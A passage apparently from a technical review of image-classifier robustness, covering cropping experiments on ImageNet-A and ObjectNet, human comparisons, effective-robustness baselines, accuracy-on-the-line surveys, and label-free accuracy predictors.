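| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2 | 38.0 | 31% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 49.3 | 22% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | 59.6 | 33% |

(The last column follows from the other two. The target of 90% is roughly the human score on ImageNet-A. AdvProp is a training method that uses perturbed images as extra examples.)

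By this measure, framing in the broad sense accounts for between a fifth and a third of the gap, and the rest remains when the image shows little except the object. ResNet-50's gain may overstate the effect of framing, because the set consists of pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, and almost any change to them could correct a few answers. But the other networks were not used to filter the pictures, and most of them gained about as much.

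Cropping removes background and also enlarges the object, because the crop is stretched to the network's usual input size. Li and colleagues separated the two effects for ResNet-50 by sorting the crops into five groups by size and feeding each group to the network at close to its original size in pixels, so that small objects lost their surroundings but stayed small. Accuracy was 16.9%, compared with 25.2% when the crops were also enlarged, so they attribute about two-thirds of the gain to removing the background and one-third to enlarging the object.

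The split depends on the order of the steps. Enlarging the whole picture, background included, to 800 by 600 pixels raised ResNet-50's accuracy only to 3.9%, even after extra training at that resolution. Enlarging seems to help mainly after the background is removed. The experiment can't separate the effect of clutter from that of unusual surroundings, because a crop removes both.

Small objects are common in ImageNet-A. In 41% of the pictures, the object's longer side took up no more than a quarter of the frame. For one group of very small objects, doubling the size of the crop raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5%. In another 2,140 pictures, the object already spanned more than half the frame. ResNet-50 classified only 11.9% of these correctly after cropping, and doubling the size added two points. This is expected in a filtered set, since a well-framed picture could only get in if ResNet-50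 misclassified it for another reason.

The volunteers knew the correct label when they drew the boxes, but a working system would not. Li and colleagues therefore also tested an automatic version, in which a detector proposed 20 regions that might contain an object, EfficientNet-B7 classified each one, and the most confident prediction became the answer. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 45.7%, or from 44.7% to 54.0% with AdvProp. These gains were roughly two-thirds of those from the hand-drawn boxes. The classifier stayed the same in each comparison, so the improvement came from the regions it was given.

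### Searching for a better crop

Taesiri and colleagues tested how many errors they could fix by cropping the picture differently. They tried the same 324 combinations of scale and position that they later used to build ImageNet-Hard, and counted a picture as solvable if a network classified at least one of the resulting crops correctly. By this measure, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.2% to 66.7% for ResNet-50, from 9.6% to 78.0% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and from 71.3% to 98.5% for CLIP. Even AlexNet reached 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

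These numbers are upper bounds, and nobody could build a classifier that reaches them by this method. One has to know the right answer in order to pick the crop that produces it. Having 324 tries also leaves a lot of room for luck. Someone guessing at random among ImageNet-A's 200 classes would hit the right one at least once with probability

1 − (199/200)³²⁴ ≈ 0.80,

which is better than ResNet-50 did. (Taesiri and colleagues put the random baseline at 100%, which assumes that guesses never repeat.) A real network tends to give the same few answers for overlapping crops, so it doesn't get 324 independent chances. Still, the 66.7% can't be read as the share of pictures that ResNet-50 would recognise if only somebody framed them properly. A stricter version with 36 crops is more informative. ResNet-50 reached 55.7% there, against a baseline of 18%, which is too large a difference to be luck,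 although the choice of those 36 crops again depended on the labels.

A usable method has to choose a crop without knowing the correct label. Taesiri and colleagues classified many zoomed-in crops of each image and kept the most confident answer, using a set of crops they had picked on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet-A, this raised accuracy to 24.7% for ViT-B/32, 16.1% for ResNet-50 and 76.6% for CLIP. For ViT-B/32, that closes about 19% of the gap to 90% accuracy, whereas the upper bound from 36 crops would close 73%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for ViT-B/32 and 5 points for CLIP.

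Part of the gain comes from the position of the objects, which are centred more reliably in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than in the other test sets. With several scales to choose from, ResNet-50 did up to 25 points better on crops around the centre of ImageNet-A pictures than on crops around other positions, and 23 points better on ObjectNet, compared with 1 to 5 points on the rest. Enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and keeping only the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 14.6%. A new model could therefore improve on ImageNet-A by zooming in on the centre more effectively, without getting better at recognising strange-looking objects. CLIP's accuracy, however, fell when Taesiri and colleagues zoomed to the centre, possibly because it relies on some of the surroundings.

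Estimates for ObjectNet vary more. Borji's 2021 reanalysis attributed 10 to 15 points of the 40-to-45-point gap to cropping. An earlier version, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), put the gain from cropping at around 30 points at best, which left a gap of at least 15 points. Framing could therefore explain between a quarter and two-thirds of the drop on ObjectNet. The lower estimate is probably safer, since the higher one was a best case.

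### Sorting the errors automatically

Cropping can show that an error persists, but not what kind of error it is. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote a program to classify errors and ran it on 962 models. The program compares a wrong answer with the correct label and assigns the error to the mildest category that fits.

For ImageNet-A, the program first checks for class overlap, where the answer is a broader class that includes the right one ("tusker" for an African elephant). It then checks for fine-grained confusion. Peychev and colleagues sorted ImageNet's classes into 161 groups whose members an untrained person might mix up, and an answer from the correct group counts as a minor error. Next, the program looks for cases where the network seems to have named a class closely related to an object that is in the picture but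 not on ImageNet's list. It finds the ten most similar training images and uses CLIP to check whether a name from outside the list fits better. Finally, it checks whether the wrong class and the right one often appear in the same pictures, as skis and ski masks do. Any remaining error counts as a plain mistake, or "model failure".

Class overlap explained less than 0.8% of the errors on ImageNet-A, as expected given how carefully its builders chose the classes. Fine-grained confusion explained up to 47% of the errors on living things, compared with up to 88% on ordinary ImageNet. Classes that often appear together explained at most 6.2%. Even for the best models, at least half of the errors fit none of the categories and were plain mistakes.

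As models become more accurate, plain mistakes make up a smaller share of their errors, and fine-grained confusions make up a steadily larger share. The number of fine-grained errors on living things first rises and then falls. A plausible explanation is that a mediocre model that used to classify a lizard as furniture first learns to classify it as the wrong kind of lizard, and only later as the right kind.

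The 6.2% is a poor guide to how often backgrounds mislead classifiers. Peychev and colleagues compared the program with human experts on one model's errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The experts attributed 52 errors to misleading associations, but the program classified only seven of them that way. The program's rule also requires the two classes to appear together in labelled pictures, so the lynx misclassified as a park bench would count as a "model failure" unless lynxes and benches often share a photograph. Some "model failures" are therefore errors that a tighter crop would fix, and the half that the program can't explain shouldn't be equated with the two-thirds or more that remained after cropping in Li and colleagues' experiment.

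Taesiri and colleagues sorted the errors more roughly for ImageNet-Hard, whose images CLIP had misclassified at every crop. For each error by EfficientNet-L2, the best network they tested, they gave the language model GPT-3.5 the names of the predicted and labeled classes. GPT-3.5 classed 39.4% of the pairs as related, such as bucket and barrel, and 60.6% as far apart, such as llama and plectrum. It never saw the images, and nearly 15% of the labels are in doubt, so some of the strange pairs may be due to wrong labels.

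### Whether people find the same images hard

The errors that remain after cropping don't seem to arise simply because the pictures are hard to make out, since people make fewer errors on such pictures than a classifier does. Li and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 pictures that they made from ImageNet-A. They dropped pictures with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 recognised once cropped, then trimmed the rest until the object filled about as much of the frame as is normal for its class in ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.6% on the trimmed pictures, up from 35.5% on the same pictures untrimmed. Two people who had studied the classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600.

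The human results come from only two people, and two others had failed a qualifying test on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The two people missed 47 of the 600 pictures in common, compared with about 29 expected if their errors were independent. The networks were also most accurate on pictures that both people got right, less accurate on those that only one got right, and least accurate on those that both missed. This suggests that people and networks find some of the same pictures difficult, although wrong labels would produce the same pattern. Even on normally framed pictures, the best network was almost 30 points less accurate than the people.

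The viewing-time experiment in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* was much larger. The researchers cropped 4,771 ImageNet and ObjectNet pictures to the object and showed each at several durations, from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern to keep viewers from using the afterimage. The 2,647 participants then had unlimited time to choose the object from a list of 50 household objects. Seven people saw each picture at each duration. A picture's minimum viewing time was the shortest duration at which more than half of them identified the object correctly.

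The table gives the accuracy of three networks on the pictures that people recognised fastest and slowest.

| Network | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 27.0 |
| ViT-L/16 (vision transformer) | 98.8 | 80.7 | 96.6 | 44.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.1 | 72.3 | 97.4 | 70.1 |

Pictures that take people longer are harder for all three. In the laboratory version of the experiment, people given ten seconds were almost always right even on the hardest pictures, so networks tend to misclassify pictures that only slow people down. Mislabelled pictures can't explain much of this, because the table includes only pictures that most people eventually identified as expected.

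People found ImageNet and ObjectNet about equally hard once the objects were cropped, but ResNet-50 did worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, by 14 points on the easiest pictures and 38 points on the hardest. Clutter and object size can't be the reason, since cropping removed most of the clutter and most of the differences in object size. This is the clearest evidence in this section that a classifier can fail to recognise the object itself, and that the failure has little to do with how hard the pictures are for people. CLIP's gap on the hardest pictures was only about two points. The experiment did not include ImageNet-A.

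People can also recognize objects in pictures chosen because a network misclassified them, if they have enough time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used pictures of rotated objects, some of which an EfficientNet had misclassified. Without a time limit, observers took two seconds on average and found the task very easy. They had already seen the same pictures briefly, which may have helped a little.

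The reasons some pictures take longer to recognise are less clear. These pictures tend to be dim, blurred, partly hidden or atypical, but existing human annotations of ImageNet pictures for attributes such as pose and lighting did not correlate with viewing time. Three measurements from a ResNet-50 did somewhat better: how late in training it learned a picture, how deep in the network its prediction stopped changing, and how small a perturbation changed the prediction. Together they sorted pictures into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy.

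### Comparing errors one image at a time

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures. The usual measure of overlap is *error consistency*. Let o be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and let e be the share one would expect from their accuracies alone. Error consistency is then

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

If a person and a network are each right on 80% of pictures, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on 68% of them (e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they match on 84%, κ is 0.5. Peychev and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues in which convolutional networks made very similar errors to one another but matched people barely more than chance.

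Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, examined how this changes as pictures become more distorted. They reanalysed existing human and model answers to distorted pictures in 16 categories. Because blur and noise are measured in different units, they placed every distortion on one scale by how much it lowered human accuracy, then divided the scale into bands. They excluded the most extreme band, in which people were only guessing.

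For almost every model and distortion, people's errors matched other people's better than the model's did. Which models came closest to people depended on how severe the distortion was. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were typically more accurate on undistorted pictures. Under severe distortion the order reversed, and with heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' error consistency with people dropped to about zero. Image-text models such as CLIP were the most consistently human-like. Each distortion level had only four participants, and a blurred photograph is not a natural adversarial example, so the ranking may not carry over to ImageNet-A. But the results show that a model's similarity to people can depend on the pictures used to measure it.

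Classifiers can now match people's accuracy more easily than they can match people's errors. On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of stronger synthetic distortions, the best models were about as accurate as the best human observer on three kinds of distortion and far more accurate on three others, including one that covers pictures in stickers.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) instead searched for disagreement between people and four classifiers trained to resist perturbations, using images optimised to make their answers differ. People agreed with these four models at close to chance level. In simulations, a model that categorised images just as people do reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement. Another 17 robust classifiers agreed with people more than the four targeted ones did on the same images, but less than people agreed with one another.

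## Surveys of many models: how far standard accuracy predicts accuracy on hard images

Researchers test whether standard accuracy predicts accuracy on hard photographs by running many trained models on both kinds of test and plotting the scores against each other.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, making about a billion predictions. They call 78 of the models standard, meaning they were trained only on ImageNet's usual training images and were not designed specifically for robustness. Another 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. (These counts add up to 194, although the paper gives the total as 204.) Most of the test conditions were synthetic, but seven used unmodified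 images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from video frames.

Among the standard models, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs very well. The share of the variation between models that a straight line accounts for (r²) was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for single frames from two video collections.

A line with a fit of 0.95 can still be several points off for individual models when their standard accuracy varies this widely, from 56.5% for AlexNet to over 80%. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, for example, have the same standard accuracy but differ by five points on ObjectNet.

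### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues wanted to separate a model's robustness to a change of images from its overall accuracy. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points rather than 5, so they would call the first model more robust.

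The size of the drop isn't a fair measure by itself, because the drop one should expect depends on where a model starts. They therefore compare each model with an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy. Let acc₁(f) be model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one, and let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the fitted line gives for a standard accuracy of x. The model's *effective robustness* is

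ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

They fit the line to standard models only, after converting every accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. In plain percentages, a rising straight line would eventually pass 100%. The logit scale avoids this by stretching the two ends, so that going from 90% to 95% covers about the same distance as going from 50% to 68%. The baseline is then

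logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b,

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line.

Suppose that for some test set w is 1 and b is −0.69, which halves the odds of a correct answer. A standard accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, so β is 66.7%. A standard accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, so β is 81.8%. The model that went from 80% to 75% therefore has an effective robustness of +8.3 points, and the one that went from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −5.8 points.

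A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Suppose somebody had made the 80% model by applying a robustness method to a standard model that scored 88%. On the same line, the original would score 78.6% on the shifted test, so the method has made the model worse on both tests. To catch this, Taori and colleagues also define *relative robustness*, which compares the modified model f′ with the model f it came from:

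τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

In this example τ is −3.6 points. They count a method as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

### How little the robustness methods achieved

Most of the robustness methods left models on the line for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on much more data, and their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, ρ was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, about 1.5 for several models trained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 for an EfficientNet-L2 that used 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection had a ρ of −0.23, so training on a large dataset did not guarantee a gain.

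The gains were far larger on ImageNet-R, the set of renditions, where ρ reached 29.1 points for a model with extra data and 22.7 for an adversarially trained one, which also had positive relative robustness. Adversarially trained models also beat the line on video when they had to classify every frame correctly in a run of nearly identical frames, by 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. But for the ResNet-50 versions, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the plain network was usually more accurate on those videos.

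Many earlier studies measured robustness on blurred, noisy or adversarially perturbed images, hoping the results would carry over to natural images. Taori and colleagues checked this by correlating robustness on synthetic tests with effective robustness on natural ones across models, excluding the standard models.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to perturbation attacks |
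|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Single video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Robustness to corrupted images carries over weakly to photographs and hardly at all to ImageNet-A. The relationship is stronger in some cases. Among models that used robustness methods other than adversarial training, the correlation between performance on corrupted images and on ImageNet-R was 0.76. A good score on corrupted images may therefore help predict how a model handles drawings and sculptures, but it is a poor predictor of how the model handles a photograph of, for example, an overturned chair.

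### The knee in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A doesn't follow a single line. The plot has a sharp bend, or "knee", at the standard accuracy of ResNet-50, the filter model. Models below that accuracy score close to the chance level of 0.5%. Above it, each further point of standard accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. (Standard accuracy here covers only the same 200 classes, on which good models already exceed 90%. Going from 94% to 95% removes a sixth of a model's remaining errors, so a point is a bigger step than it sounds.)

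Taori and colleagues regard most of the bend as an artefact of the filtering, which kept only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Weaker networks get most of these images wrong too. Stronger networks get some of them right, so their accuracy on the test rises sharply.

Fitting a straight line to such data makes some models appear effectively robust when none are. The five invented models in this table follow one rule exactly. Their accuracy on hard images stays at 1% until standard accuracy reaches 92%, then rises 8 points for each further point of standard accuracy. The third column comes from fitting one line to all five on the logit scale.

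| Standard accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Prediction of the single line (%) | Apparent effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 88 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 92 | 1 | 4.3 | −3.3 |
| 94 | 17 | 9.6 | +7.4 |
| 96 | 33 | 25.9 | +7.1 |

None of these models is unusually robust or fragile, but the two most accurate appear to have gained seven points of robustness, and the one at the knee of the curve appears fragile. A researcher who introduced the 94% model with a new training method could easily credit the method for the apparent gain.

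Taori and colleagues instead fitted one line below the knee and another above it. By this measure, robustness methods made little difference on ImageNet-A. The steeper line is still hard to use, because it multiplies errors in standard accuracy by eight. A score of 94% on 10,000 images is uncertain by about half a percentage point either way, which can shift the expected ImageNet-A score by up to four points.

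The same thing happened with Swag, a language test built by filtering against a model. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models that exist at the time. Later models made slower progress on the unfiltered sets, although the initial drops were smaller.

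### Where the line holds and where it fails

The 2020 survey was limited to ImageNet, and most of its models were convolutional networks. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) covered more than 3,000 models and a much wider range of data. Many of the models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Others classified satellite images or animals photographed by automatic wildlife cameras, or estimated the position of objects in computer-generated scenes.

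The line appeared in most of these settings. It accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2, at least 99% on four alternative test sets for CIFAR-10, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Older methods very different from neural networks, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, fell on the same line. Training for longer, using more of the same training images or changing a network's settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

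Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on new data very poorly for microscope slides of possible tumours. Models that were right on 95% of slides from hospitals seen in training scored between 50%, which is chance level, and 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. On wildlife pictures, the fit was 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.54 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

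It is hard to tell from a description of a shift whether the linear relationship between standard and shifted accuracy will hold. Adding artificial fog to CIFAR-10 images gave a fit of 0.99, while adding plain random noise gave 0.44. When Miller and colleagues instead used noise whose statistics matched those of the images, the fit rose to 0.93, as they expected from their mathematical theory of the relationship. That theory also assumes that nobody chose the shift by looking at the models' errors, which is not true of ImageNet-A.

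### When the more accurate model does worse

Standard accuracy is uninformative if it correlates only weakly with accuracy on hard images, and misleading if the correlation is negative. Surveys up to 2022 had reported hardly any negative correlations. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this was partly because of how the surveys chose their models.

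They returned to the tumour slides with ten copies of the network DenseNet-121 that differed only in the random seed used for their initial training. They retrained the last layer of each copy ten times and kept a model after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within each copy, accuracy on the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy on the familiar hospitals rose. The effect was small, so they also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of a group to rely on different features. These models covered a wider range and showed the downward trend clearly, often after an initial stretch in which both accuracies rose.

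When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten copies on one plot, the downward trend disappeared. The plot showed a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on familiar hospitals but very different accuracy on the new one, the pattern an earlier large survey had reported. A survey that includes only one fully trained version of each model can miss a trade-off in the same way. Teney and colleagues also found downward trends, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets.

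Their explanation is that models can rely on the background. Suppose one kind of bird nearly always appears over water in the training pictures but over land in the test pictures. A model that relies more on the background will then be more accurate on pictures like those it was trained on and less accurate on the test pictures.

None of these experiments used the hard ImageNet sets, and the bird pictures are partly synthetic, so the results don't overturn those for ObjectNet or ImageNetV2. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common such trade-offs are. Their finding matters more for choosing between versions of one model. Developers commonly keep the version with the highest standard accuracy, so if a trade-off exists, they discard the more robust versions before anyone tests their robustness.

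### CLIP and the choice of baseline

CLIP, which appeared after the 2020 survey, was far more accurate on hard images than the survey's trend line would predict from its standard accuracy. In Taesiri and colleagues' tests, a large CLIP model had slightly lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 but scored 30 points higher on ObjectNet.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object to the way such comparisons measure robustness. The baseline predicts a model's accuracy on hard images from its accuracy on ImageNet, where models trained on ImageNet have an advantage. CLIP was trained on other images, so its ImageNet accuracy understates its accuracy on images like those it was trained on. The baseline's prediction for CLIP is therefore too low, which makes CLIP look more robust.

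They tested this by training CLIP-style models on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned pictures. They also built a test set from the same source and labeled it by matching captions to ImageNet class names. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models. When they plotted it against accuracy on the YFCC test set, the order reversed, so each group looked more robust when the comparison used test data from the other group's training source.

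Their remedy is to predict from both accuracies at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test set drawn from the other training source, then

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

which is a plane instead of a line. They repeated the exercise with LAION-15M, a sample of captioned pictures from the web. The table gives effective robustness in points, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. They left out ImageNet-A because of its filtering.

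| Comparison | Training data | Baseline from ImageNet alone | Baseline from both test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |

Adding a second predictor can never worsen the fit to the models used for fitting, so models left out of the fitting provide a better test. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, the second predictor reduced the average prediction error from 22.6 points to 2.6. For CLIP models further trained on ImageNet, it barely changed the overall error and increased the error on sketches.

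Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-like models have no more effective robustness than ordinary classifiers. This is a good answer to whether learning from captions makes a model especially resistant to unfamiliar images. It is less useful to someone choosing a model for household photographs, because CLIP's lead on ObjectNet does not depend on the baseline used to calculate effective robustness.

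The choice of second test set may also remove some of what researchers want to measure. LAION's images come from the web and probably include many drawings, so accuracy on them is partly accuracy on drawings. This may explain why it helps to predict accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. The method works only when researchers know what data a model was trained on, so they can't apply it to models with private training data.

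In the same study, even with both baselines, the effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models had a standard deviation of about 4 points on ObjectNet, compared with about 0.6 on ImageNetV2. A lead of three or four points over the original line on ObjectNet is therefore within the normal scatter.

### Whether the line still holds

Recent surveys confirm that standard accuracy leaves much of the difference in models' accuracy on hard images unexplained once the pool includes image-text models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared a large collection of models on shifted test sets and found that image-text models took 14 of the top 15 places. The best of them reached 87%, and the best self-supervised model with large-scale training reached 79%. These are raw accuracies with no baseline subtracted, so they don't contradict Shi and colleagues. The survey also reran earlier studies whose findings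 conflicted with its own. It reproduced most of those findings when it used pools of models like the original ones, so the disagreements came largely from which models each study included.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that even where the line fits well, a test set's average score can hide groups of pictures on which the line breaks down. They wrote a program, OODSelect, to search for such groups, and found coherent ones in widely used benchmarks. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, they separated out the pictures that models got wrong most often, so as not to confuse a misleading association with plain difficulty.

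Like the filtering behind ImageNet-A, a search of this kind selects pictures by how models do on them. With enough pictures and few enough models, it would find some on which the more accurate models do worse by chance. A group of such pictures is convincing evidence only if the pattern recurs in models that the search didn't use.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question the benchmarks themselves. If a shifted test set never reverses the associations that a model has learned, relying on them does not reduce the model's accuracy, and accuracy on the standard and shifted tests will rise together. The 2026 conference version concludes that many popular benchmarks have this flaw and so miss the failures they are supposed to detect. On this view, how well a line fits the results depends partly on the test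 set. The line for ObjectNet would then reflect its particular mixture of rooms and viewpoints, and a shift that reversed the usual pairings of objects and backgrounds could produce a quite different pattern.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Other measures can predict accuracy on new images without labels for those images. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. They found that where accuracy on new images is a linear function of accuracy on familiar ones, agreement on new images is also a linear function of agreement on familiar ones, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

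An engineer can therefore find the line without labelling any new pictures. Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 80% of ordinary images agree on about 67% of the new ones, and pairs that agree on 90% agree on about 82%. These figures fit the halved-odds line from the earlier example, so a network with 85% standard accuracy should score about 74% on the new images. In this simplest form, the method ranks models exactly as standard accuracy does, because every model's estimate comes from the same rising line, but it also estimates how far each model's accuracy will fall.

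Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten label-free predictors on 29 datasets, using 1,444 models in all and 109 for the ImageNet test sets. They scored each predictor by rank correlation, which is 1 if it puts the models in exactly the right order and about 0 if it does no better than shuffling them. The four that did best overall work in different ways:

- *Agreement* is the method of Baek and colleagues.
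- *ATC* finds the confidence level that a model exceeds on a share of ordinary images equal to its accuracy, then counts how many new images exceed the same level.
- *COTT* measures how far a model's predictions on the new images are from the known mix of classes in ordinary ones.
- *Neighbourhood invariance* alters each new picture slightly and records how often the model's answer stays the same.

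| Predictor | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.197 |
| ATC | 0.993 | 0.794 | 0.742 | 0.961 | 0.503 |
| COTT | 0.986 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.987 | 0.530 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.845 | 0.875 | 0.859 | 0.846 | 0.818 |

Agreement ranks models almost correctly on ObjectNet but close to randomly on ImageNet-A. Neighbourhood invariance, at 0.818, is the only one of the ten predictors that passes 0.7 on ImageNet-A. The other predictors' weaker results can't be explained by the many older models that score close to zero there, because if those scores made the order of models mostly chance, no predictor could have reached 0.818.

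It doesn't work on every dataset, since its correlation on the tumour slides was −0.51, and agreement did worse at −0.64. Standard accuracy was not among the ten predictors, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of them predicts better than it does. Any measure of how closely a model's representations resemble people's would also have to beat these methods, because they need little computation and no human data.

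### Correlation and cause

Every study in this section that compares finished models is observational. The models differ in design, data, training method and size at once, and their makers mostly kept the versions that did well on ImageNet. A line fitted to such models can help predict how accurate another model of the same sort will be on hard images, but it can't show that raising a model's standard accuracy, by whatever means, will raise its accuracy on those images.

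Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between a model's accuracy on pictures with altered colours and its reliability on video. More accurate models do better on both, so these correlations don't show that training on altered colours would make a model steadier on video. When Taori and colleagues controlled for standard accuracy, the correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5, though they used more carefully cleaned videos, which may explain part of the difference. They also tested a model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. It lost only 1 point when the saturation of the test pictures changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary model, but it lost 18 points on video, compared with 19 for the ordinary model.

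A correlation that remains after accounting for standard accuracy need not be causal either. Effective robustness to changes in brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, among the highest of the synthetic tests. But a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of varying brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, about the same as a comparable model without that training.

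A large number of models can also make a survey's results seem more certain than they are. Dozens of the 204 models are versions of ResNet-50 with one change each, so the survey provides far fewer than 204 independent pieces of evidence. A correlation among the models may depend heavily on a few families.

The same limit applies to the explanation of CLIP's high scores. *Beyond Accuracy* infers from its ranking that the amount of data can't be the whole reason and that the language side of these models probably contributes. Fang and colleagues, who trained models to investigate the question in 2022, attributed the advantage to the pictures the models learned from. A ranking of finished models fits both explanations, because the models that learned from captions also learned from different pictures. Separating the two requires training models that differ only in their pictures or only in whether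 they learn from captions.

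## How current models rank on different measures

Recent models have almost the same standard accuracy but differ widely on hard photographs. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them under one protocol. They trained a linear probe for each network on ImageNet, then ran that probe on the other test sets. They set the image size so that every network divided each image into 1,024 patches.

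| Network | Learned from | Standard | ReaL | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | captions | 89.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | unlabelled images | 88.4 | 90.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | other networks' outputs | 88.0 | 90.3 | 81.3 | 68.4 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | captions | 87.9 | 89.7 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 29.5 |
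| EVA-CLIP | captions | 87.9 | 89.5 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled images | 87.3 | 89.9 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | unlabelled images | 85.9 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| Franca | unlabelled images | 84.8 | 89.2 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

(ReaL consists of ImageNet's validation pictures with corrected labels. ImageNet-C contains the artificially corrupted pictures of Hendrycks and Dietterich, and its column gives an error score, so lower is better.)

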